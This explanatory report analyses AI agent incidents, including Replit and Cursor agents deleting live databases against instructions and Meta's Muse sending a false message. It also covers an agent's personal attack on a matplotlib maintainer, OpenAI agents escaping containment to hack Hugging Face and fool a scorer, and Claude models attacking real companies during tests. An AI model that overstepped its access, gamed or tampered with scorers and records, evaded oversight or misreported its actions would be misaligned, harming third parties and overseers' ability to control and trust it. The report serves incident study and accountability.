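After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which customers use. This fits Amazon's explanation that the outage was user error, since people need supervision too. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare company Veradigm, said in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* that nobody should have so much access without peer review, "AI or not".

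Someone with the correct permissions may still make a bad decision, which a second reviewer could catch. By adding peer review, Amazon therefore suggests that it saw a risk in unsupervised decisions as well as in the role. This inference is weaker if "peer review for production access" means that a colleague approves the access once rather than each change. Either way, Kiro would still propose the same deletion, and Amazon mentioned no change to Kiro itself in its statement.

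Amazon again blamed a person in March 2026, after four serious incidents on its shopping site in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

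Six days later, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Amazon as saying that the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI". Amazon now said that its systems had let a user error affect too much. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier account, in which the outage began with an agent's bad advice. The deleted reference is weaker evidence, because the author may have removed it after finding that it was wrong.

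### Settings that mislead and settings that permit

Some users blame themselves. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent deleted the live site, including a database with years of course material. Nolan traces this to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which meant the automation couldn't distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev, who later recovered the data, wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" and removed checks that would have prevented the deletion.

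His explanation accounts for more than Amazon's. The setup mistake misled the agent about what it was deleting, so a careful person with the same information might have deleted the same things. A broad permission explains how an agent was able to delete something, but not why it did.

In three other incidents, users and companies divided the blame differently.

| Incident | Who blamed whom | What access explains | What it does not explain |
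|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a live database, July 2025 | The user blamed the agent and Replit, and Replit's chief executive accepted that the product had failed | The agent could alter live data | Why it did so after an order to change nothing |
| Cursor's agent deletes PocketOS's database, April 2026 | The founder of PocketOS blamed two suppliers and the AI industry | One command could delete the data and the backups | Why the agent deleted anything without asking |
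| Meta's Muse sends a buyer to a user's home, September 2026 | The user first blamed Muse, then found that he had given it a broad permission | Muse could send the user's address | Why it told the buyer that the user was there |

Replit sells an agent that builds software from instructions in plain English. The investor Jason Lemkin was testing it when it deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies, although he had told it to make no further changes. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He accepted the blame on Replit's behalf without explaining why the agent had ignored Lemkin's instruction, and the fix he announced only changed what the agent could access.

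Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, he describes how an AI agent deleted the company's live database and its attached backups in nine seconds, with a single command to the hosting company Railway. Crane was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had run into a problem with login credentials and used an access token it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also let the agent delete data.

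*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports a 30-hour outage and says that PocketOS recovered its data two days later. It also wrongly says that Anthropic operated Cursor. The mistake matters for assigning blame because Anthropic trained the model, while Cursor's maker built the software around it.

Crane blamed an industry that was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was making them safe, rather than "one bad agent or one bad API" (an API is the interface through which programs send commands). This resembles the structural view of Zwetsloot and Dafoe. It also applies to PocketOS, which had left a powerful token where an agent could find it. But the agent had also ignored a rule against taking destructive actions without permission.

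### The Muse sale

Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's personal agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. Muse accepted an offer for a 15-dollar keyboard and gave the buyer Robb's home address. The buyer arrived at about 9.15 p.m., received the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, and left angry at 9.38, all before Robb knew anything about it.

Early reports relied on Robb's complaint that he had not approved the deal. The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own* appeared before Meta had commented and presented the case as an agent exceeding its authority. Robb then went through the records with Meta. According to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, the records showed that he had chosen "Allow Always" when Muse asked to send messages to buyers. The message template included a pickup address he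 had entered himself. Meta found no breach of its privacy rules but, according to Robb, promised to explain the permission more clearly.

The setting explains how the buyer got the address. It explains the sale less well, because Robb thought he would still approve each offer after giving permission to send messages. If many users would assume the same, the fault lies largely in the wording of the prompt, as Meta seems to concede in its promise. Robb had not given permission to claim that he was at home. That false message may have been an automatic reply rather than something the model wrote. If so, it is a flaw in the product's design and reveals little about the model.

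For another item, Muse appeared to suggest that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Meta acknowledged that this was the agent's error. Robb had given Muse permission to send messages, but that could not explain why it suggested a price that contradicted his instructions.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

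In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project required human involvement in new contributions and had reserved this task for beginners. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked him personally and accused him of prejudice.

In his series of posts *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls the incident a first-of-its-kind case of misaligned behaviour outside the laboratory. He found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was operating the account, but a person could still have ordered the attack.

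The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, rejected the account of a machine bullying a person. It asked who had set up the agent and whether people had told it what to post or told it to react angrily. It suspected that the incident was a laboratory experiment and asked whether Shambaugh had a connection to Anthropic. It argued that, in its reviews of AI laboratories' research, signs of autonomy had disappeared once the instructions became known. It wanted researchers to study software liability instead, including how to divide responsibility among developers and users.

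The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later and described a private "social experiment". If that account is true, the suspicion of a laboratory test was wrong, but the questions about the agent's instructions were good ones. The operator had run the agent on OpenClaw, a program for autonomous agents, and told it to fix scientific software and blog frequently. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down when it was right.

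The same file told the agent not to be an "asshole", and the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. People therefore appear to have made the agent combative and let it publish without review, but there is no evidence that they asked for this post. They may not have written the whole file, because OpenClaw lets agents edit their own personality files and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down appeared.

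Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent acted without direction, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. Shambaugh was the target of the attack, and his estimates rest partly on the word of the operator, who was anonymous, left the agent running for six days after the attack, and had reason to play down any involvement.

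He argues that it hardly matters whether somebody ordered the post, because personal attacks have become easy to make and hard to trace either way. That is a sound point about the danger to potential victims, but the difference matters as evidence about alignment. If somebody ordered the post, it shows that the model failed to refuse. If nobody did, it shows that a model can turn a mildly combative personality into a personal attack. Engineers could test the effect of the provocative lines by giving the same personality file to several models, rejecting their work many times, and then repeating the test without those lines. They still could not easily tell which model attacked Shambaugh, because the operator had switched between models from several companies.

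Blame also depended on whose account people read first. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. *No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI systems, notes that these comments appeared mainly where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog rather than to Shambaugh's account or the original discussion.

### Why an agent's apology is weak evidence

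Agents apologised or confessed in all four cases. Cursor's agent listed the safety rules it had broken, told Crane that "you never asked me to delete anything", and said it had decided on its own to delete the data to fix the credential problem. A language model writes such an explanation after the event, in response to a question that already implies a fault. It can correctly identify the rules it broke by comparing them with the log, without revealing what produced the action.

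Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's fluent explanation can leave out the factor that changed its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and offered other plausible reasons instead. Those models are old and the questions were artificial, so the experiment does not show how often a current agent's confession is wrong.

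The agents' own statements contain errors too. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he could not restore his database, but he later found that he could. MJ Rathbun claimed in one comment both that it had deployed itself and that its operator had given it guidance, and Shambaugh advised against trusting the comment much. In its apology, quoted by Tom's Hardware, MJ Rathbun promised to "do better about reading project policies". Not knowing matplotlib's policy might explain why it submitted the code, but not why it attacked the person who rejected the code.

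In its apology, Muse accurately described the buyer's wasted journey and admitted that the false message had made matters worse. But Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* noted that Robb's screenshots did not show why Muse had released the address, and that finding out would require a log or an explanation from Meta. Robb learned about the "Allow Always" setting from the records, after he had told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without asking him.

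An apology is also poor evidence that an agent has changed. According to MJ Rathbun's personality file, the agent started each session with only its files as memory, so a promise would affect later sessions only if the agent saved it to a file. Investigators can still use a confession as a list of claims to check. They can confirm from the log whether anyone asked Cursor's agent to delete data and which token it used, but not whether it "decided" to delete the data for the reason it gave.

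## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

Investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, could read what OpenAI's agents wrote while planning it. This is better evidence than an apology written afterwards, but it became public only on 26 August, six weeks after the attack. By then, two other accounts of the attack were circulating.

### From an unknown agent to OpenAI

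On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and carried out the whole attack. The company did not know which model was involved. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the breach as part of a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. Anyone who remembered GTG-1002 had good reason to assume that a state or a criminal group had launched the agent.

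OpenAI did not suspect itself either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. In the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of 26 August, OpenAI describes how the two companies made the connection. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems on 19 July. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Threat-intelligence teams use similar clues, but this attribution is more secure than most of theirs because the two companies matched their evidence and OpenAI, the company responsible, confirmed it.

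On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted its part in the break-in in a post titled *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests for the test. OpenAI said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. It called the break-in an unprecedented cyber incident, and mentioned alignment only in the last of the five measures it was taking.

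Hugging Face also believed the attacker was trying to steal test solutions. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the attacker. Most of those actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face referred to "the agent", in the singular.

OpenAI asked METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to examine its agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased model powered roughly 95 per cent of the agents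 involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. In August it disclosed that agents had also broken into its internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

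### The signs since May

Agents had been getting round OpenAI's restrictions for two months before the attack, and staff had noticed some of it.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to get past a network block, then began leaving notes for one another on an internal server | No reported response |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | One team observed this and some of the messages |
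| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Security staff found the takeover and rebuilt the server |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | Resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not know |
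| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

OpenAI writes in its technical report that leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board and its significance. On-call staff had connected the June alert with a message board more than a week earlier, but this information did not reach the people deciding whether to resume.

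OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, which means only that one was possible. The post published with it, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says the signals "should have" triggered one, which comes close to admitting a failure.

The events of May are also important evidence about the models, because the agents were not taking a hacking test at the time and, unlike the later agents, had not been told to hack anything. One had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which was impossible because it had no internet access. It tried to exploit the internal server to get out. Another needed a missing file of protein data and left a note asking other agents for it.

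### The causes OpenAI named

In its August post, OpenAI identified four patterns of misalignment. The first was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the testing setup, copied the original and received a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that such probing had increased over a training run that contributed to the unreleased model.

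Another factor was the model's persistence. OpenAI had trained it to keep working on long tasks, and it rarely gave up. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Part of the difference may be because an agent stuck on a hard task runs for longer and has more chances to find the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join.

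OpenAI also blamed the agents' unauthorised communication with one another and their readiness to adopt one another's goals. It thinks the communication grew out of training them to work in teams. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, because its instructions covered only the test target, not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

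This example is hard to classify under Shah and colleagues' scheme. It does not look like what they call a mistake, because the agent knew that Hugging Face was outside its task. But the agent may have been wrong about who was entitled to give permission. Wijk and colleagues report a researcher's suggestion that the agents obeyed such messages because they had learned in training to cooperate with other agents in certain settings. If so, the error came from training, and Shah and colleagues would count it as misalignment even if the agent sincerely believed it had permission.

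Other causes on OpenAI's list lay in the company's own practices rather than the model's dispositions. The company had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers, such as instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. It had programs that monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. According to OpenAI, the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company also admitted weaknesses in how it passed on early warnings.

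CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* paraphrases OpenAI as concluding that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI's technical report has a chapter of lessons on each subject and does not rank them. Its wording on alignment is more guarded than the paraphrase suggests, describing "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents.

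"Outlier" is a fair description of an attack by 700 agents but a poor one of the behaviour behind it, since OpenAI's own figures show agents probing their surroundings more and more often as training went on. So although the paraphrase overstates OpenAI's conclusion, it is closer to the evidence than "outlier" is. OpenAI clearly changed its account between July, when it presented the break-in as a cyber incident, and late August, when it described it as a case of misalignment as well.

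### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues disagreed with the earlier explanation of the motive. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to submit a secret code, called a flag, which it is supposed to obtain by exploiting a particular weakness. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without exploiting anything. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they could deceive it.

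OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag and did not include the stricter scorer the agents expected, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting what they already had.

To estimate how common this motive was, the investigators had AI programs label the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. If these numbers are right, OpenAI's July explanation had some basis but was incomplete. By 26 August, OpenAI had still not quite settled on an explanation. Its technical report describes agents trying to steal solutions, while its post explains that most of them already had the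 correct flag.

The difference matters because an agent that steals an answer is taking a shortcut, while one that studies its examiner to fool it is also planning to hide what it did. Of the agents whose records the investigators examined, at least 20 per cent showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7 per cent managed to falsify some entries in small experiments. In every case the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not a person. They also made no effort to disguise their written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitoring programs read. That is reassuring about those programs for now, but a model that learned people were reading its reasoning might behave differently.

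Most agents knew that they were exceeding their task. Of the 533 active on the board during the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the activity as out of scope and unethical, but expected it to help the group. Some agents with the same training refused, including one that wrote that breaking into Hugging Face was "clearly unethical. We won't."

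### The limits of the independent investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. METR and Redwood took no payment for the assessment. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, but the investigators said nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where noted.

OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the final week. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add about whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not run the unreleased model. The public has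 only OpenAI's account of the training, including its claim that rewards encouraged the behaviour. That claim is easier to believe because OpenAI was admitting a fault of its own.

Many transcripts were far too long for the three people investigating to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that they overlooked for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They also suspected it was too charitable to the agents it was studying.

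After OpenAI's admission, METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents, with outsiders able to run the models and analyse the training data. By then it had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI also did not publish the exact prompt it had given the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. According to a summary by Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI told the agents to use only the specified weakness and said they would fail if they used any other approach. If the summary is accurate, OpenAI did not invite the attack, but it gave the agents a reason to hide their methods from a scorer.

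### Bad management, reward hacking or loss of control

Nobody disputes that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without orders. People disagree about which fact deserves to be called the cause.

The case for blaming OpenAI's management is strong. The company gave persistent hacking agents tasks that may have been impossible, removed the usual safeguards, connected the agents to a shared server and did not monitor their reasoning. It resumed testing about a day after finding that agents had taken over that server. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. On this evidence, OpenAI could have prevented the break-in with measures it already had.

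But a hundredfold reduction may still leave a lot of risk when a company runs so many agents. OpenAI gave the ratio but not the underlying rates. Suppose that, without safeguards, 1,000 out of 20,000 agents would attack outside systems. A hundredfold reduction would leave ten, and in July a single agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. Other safeguards might stop those ten, but the agents would still try to attack. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had hacked real systems during tests, so the habits of OpenAI's staff cannot be the whole explanation.

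Zvi Mowshowitz argues against the management reading in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. He says that better infrastructure and safeguards will not be enough as models improve, and that developers have to repair the training process but do not know how. The researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also doubted that better security controls alone would prevent similar incidents.

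Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the future of AI, gave a less alarming interpretation in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026). He said the models had followed the goal OpenAI set in an unexpected way and "didn’t deviate from that fundamental goal". He contrasted this with a model that pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another, and saw no sign of scheming or of attempts to mislead users. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Fortune that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it used a mode that only simulates the result, which fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's view.

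Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke the day after OpenAI's admission, and part of his description has since become harder to defend. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. One wrote that "we’ve diverged" from the original task into work for the "swarm". OpenAI found that some had stopped considering what would help with their own task and looked for credentials and access that might be useful to the group. Those agents were no longer pursuing the goal OpenAI gave them, even if the group was still trying to pass the test. His point about misleading people is easier to defend, since the known deception was aimed at software.

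The term "reward hacking" does not settle whether the models were misaligned. Shah and colleagues treat specification gaming, which includes reward hacking, as one of the two sources of misalignment. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also quoted by Nolan, called it a symptom of rising misalignment in recent models. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the break-in a "textbook-perfect" case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators did not intend, a description that could define either reward hacking or misalignment. People who say it was "only" reward hacking usually mean that the model had no secret long-term plan, and the published evidence supports that claim.

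Whether this was a loss of control depends partly on the threshold used. The agents operated outside OpenAI's control for days, but the company regained control soon after it noticed, so the incident falls well short of the threshold in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It clearly meets the broad definition in the bill by Hawley and Blumenthal. On the scale proposed by Stix and colleagues, it probably ranks as a deviation, though a severe one. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", but it did not explicitly say that this was one.

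The best argument for calling the incident a loss of control is that OpenAI tried to constrain the agents and failed. Staff rebuilt the server, blocked the known routes and removed the shared credentials, but the agents were back on the internet within two days. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The attack on Hugging Face also ended without OpenAI detecting and stopping it. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues suspect that an unrelated process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest.

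On the other hand, no agent resisted being switched off or copied the model to a place OpenAI could not reach. Once staff understood what was happening, they stopped the tests, and by 25 July they had stopped all use of the unreleased model. Nolan notes that a model nobody could locate or shut down would be a different and harder problem. Staff had lost oversight, because they could have stopped the agents sooner but did not know they needed to. Whether they had also lost control depends largely on how "control" is defined, but Hugging Face suffered the same damage either way.

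| Point in dispute | Fact or words? | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking or misalignment | Words | It was both, on the definitions of Shah and colleagues |
| Whether the agents kept to their assigned goal | Fact | Many did, but some sacrificed their own task for the group |
| Whether they tried to deceive people | Fact | The transcripts show attempts to deceive a scorer, with little sign of attempts to deceive people |
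| Whether it was a loss of control | Mostly words | OpenAI failed to contain the agents but could stop them once it knew |
| Whether ordinary safeguards would work on stronger models | Fact | Unknown, since OpenAI's experiments covered existing models |
| Whether the model would cause worse harm elsewhere | Fact | Unknown, because it lay outside the independent investigation |

What should happen next depends mostly on the two unknowns in the table. If ordinary safeguards will also hold back much stronger models, better management is most of the remedy. Otherwise, companies could manage their tests impeccably and still have incidents like this one. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, took the more worried view on her personal blog, Planned Obsolescence, where she called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one.

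### Whether talk of "rogue AI" protects the company

A headline about rogue AI can make OpenAI look like a second victim. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a similar point about the Uber crash, where attention to the car's technology hid a decision to switch off its brake. OpenAI also ran its models with safeguards switched off. Saying "the models escaped" presents carelessness as an accident, in Stone's terms, because it leaves out who made that decision, who rewarded the models for getting round obstacles and who restarted the tests in July.

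Companies can even benefit from how an incident is described. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, complained that the public was hearing two narratives about this one, each bending "conveniently toward what's good for its author". OpenAI's July post gives some grounds for this suspicion. OpenAI stressed its models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to them. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which distributes open models, contributed a statement that AI safety would be solved "in the open", with broad access to AI.

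The objection is weaker against what OpenAI published in August, which listed the company's missing safeguards, the June alert and the rewards that had encouraged the behaviour. The headlines of Nolan's and Forlini's articles used the word "rogue", while OpenAI called the actions "unintended" and "misaligned". OpenAI's statement that "no human directed" the agents' dangerous actions is accurate about the attack, but readers could easily take it to mean that no human decision had led to the attack.

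Dropping the word would have a drawback too. If every account described the incident only as a badly run test, readers would learn that OpenAI should have isolated its server, but might never hear that an agent assigned to complete a spreadsheet had tried to break out in May. A writer can include both facts by saying that OpenAI trained a model that hacks its way around obstacles and then ran it without adequate supervision.

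### Who is responsible when an agent hacks

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A model cannot commit this offence, but prosecutors would have had a straightforward case against an OpenAI employee who did what these agents did. One agent wrote that "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token" and described this as arguably unauthorised, which would be close to a confession if a person had written it.

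Prosecutors would have to show that a human had the required intent. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack test targets inside a closed environment, and nothing published suggests that anyone wanted them to enter Hugging Face. Some offences in the Act require only recklessness about the damage, or no particular state of mind about it, but even these require intentional access. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the main access offence to exclude careless intrusions. In Britain, the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 similarly requires that a person intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised.

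American companies can be guilty of crimes, usually because an employee committed one on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. An AI agent is not legally an employee. Another doctrine punishes a person who wilfully causes somebody or something else to carry out a criminal act. This doctrine fits the operators behind GTG-1002 well, because they chose the victims and used Claude to attack them, but it does not fit a tester whose agents chose a victim on their own.

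A prosecutor who argued that OpenAI deliberately avoided learning the truth would have to meet the demanding standard for wilful blindness that the US Supreme Court set in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI's staff investigated the June alert and the July outage but drew the wrong conclusions, which looks much more like negligence, and negligence does not meet that standard.

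The same conduct could be judged differently if it happened again. Before July 2026, OpenAI's managers could claim that they did not expect hundreds of agents to attack another company, but they can no longer claim that. Someone who runs the same model in the same conditions, knowing that it is practically certain to break into outside systems, would be much closer to intending the break-in.

Civil law offers more ways to hold a company responsible, each with its own difficulty.

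| Claim by a victim | Does it require intent? | Main difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Civil suit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Yes | The victim has to prove a violation of the Act, including intentional access |
| Negligence | No | Courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss between strangers |
| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | No | Courts ask whether reasonable care could have removed the danger |
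| Breach of contract | Usually no | The terms of OpenAI's customer account would have to cover the agents' conduct |

Negligence fits the facts best. OpenAI has acknowledged earlier warnings and said monitoring would have caught the agents in time, which helps a plaintiff show that a reasonable precaution existed. The same statement weakens a claim of strict liability, because an activity that care can make safe is less likely to count as abnormally dangerous. Even in a negligence claim, Hugging Face might struggle to recover the cost of investigating the breach and replacing credentials. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused compensation to businesses that lost income because of a gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage.

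OpenAI could not defend a civil claim in California by saying that the agents acted autonomously, since Assembly Bill 316 rules out that defence. It could still blame others without whose conduct the break-in would not have happened. Users had left Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and JFrog, which made the internal server's software, had sold a product with unknown flaws. Neither is a very convincing culprit, because exposed credentials and undiscovered flaws are common, and a sandbox is meant to keep agents from exploiting them.

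Regulators can act without a victim suing. The state attorneys general who have demanded information from OpenAI can use consumer-protection laws, many of which cover unfair or deceptive practices without requiring proof of criminal intent. Such a case would depend on whether the company told the public the truth about the safety of its testing, so it could succeed without anyone deciding what the agents intended.

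## Break-ins during tests first explained as misconfiguration

After OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests for similar cases. It began on 23 July 2026, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and found three incidents the next day. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations unconnected to the tests. Anthropic called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Anthropic revised that verdict six weeks later, after experiments on the models.

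### The explanation of 30 July

The incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a secret. Irregular, an Israeli security company, had built the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines could reach the internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

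| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target | What ended the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the invented one, copied user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and used a security firm's credentials to enter its database | Simulated | The session timed out |
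| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Simulated, and later real | The model stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into another organisation's machine and read one person's details | Part of the exercise | The model used up its allowance of text |

Opus 4.7 attacked the company in four separate runs, and the other models made one attack each. Dividing the six attacks known at the time by the 141,006 runs in the July review would give a misleadingly low rate, because Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In many of those runs, Claude may never have come near a real company's systems.

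Anthropic's argument in July rested mainly on what Claude believed. The prompt had ruled out internet access, and test designers often add realistic details, so a convincing website did not clearly prove that a company was real. When Claude reached real systems while searching for the flag, it treated them as part of the exercise, "arguably reasonably" in Anthropic's view. By that account, the attacks were what Shah and colleagues call a mistake, not misalignment.

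Anthropic also said that Claude had reached the internet through an open path, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw. According to the company, Claude had kept to its assigned task and shown no sign of a goal of its own. The most recent of the three Claude models had stopped when it recognised that its target was real, which Anthropic saw as a reason for cautious optimism.

Some facts in the same report did not fit this explanation well. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided again that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines showed the year as 2026. Anthropic conceded that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, and promised more training in this area. Anthropic therefore published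 the signs of a fault in the model, but treated them as less important than the open connection.

### Testing what Mythos 5 believed

On 9 September 2026, Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its models had shown two forms of misalignment. "Biased reasoning" means a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing. "Recklessness" means it keeps trying to finish a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had reported milder cases of both in earlier models.

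The July conclusion had relied on Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude regularly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic later regretted making strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

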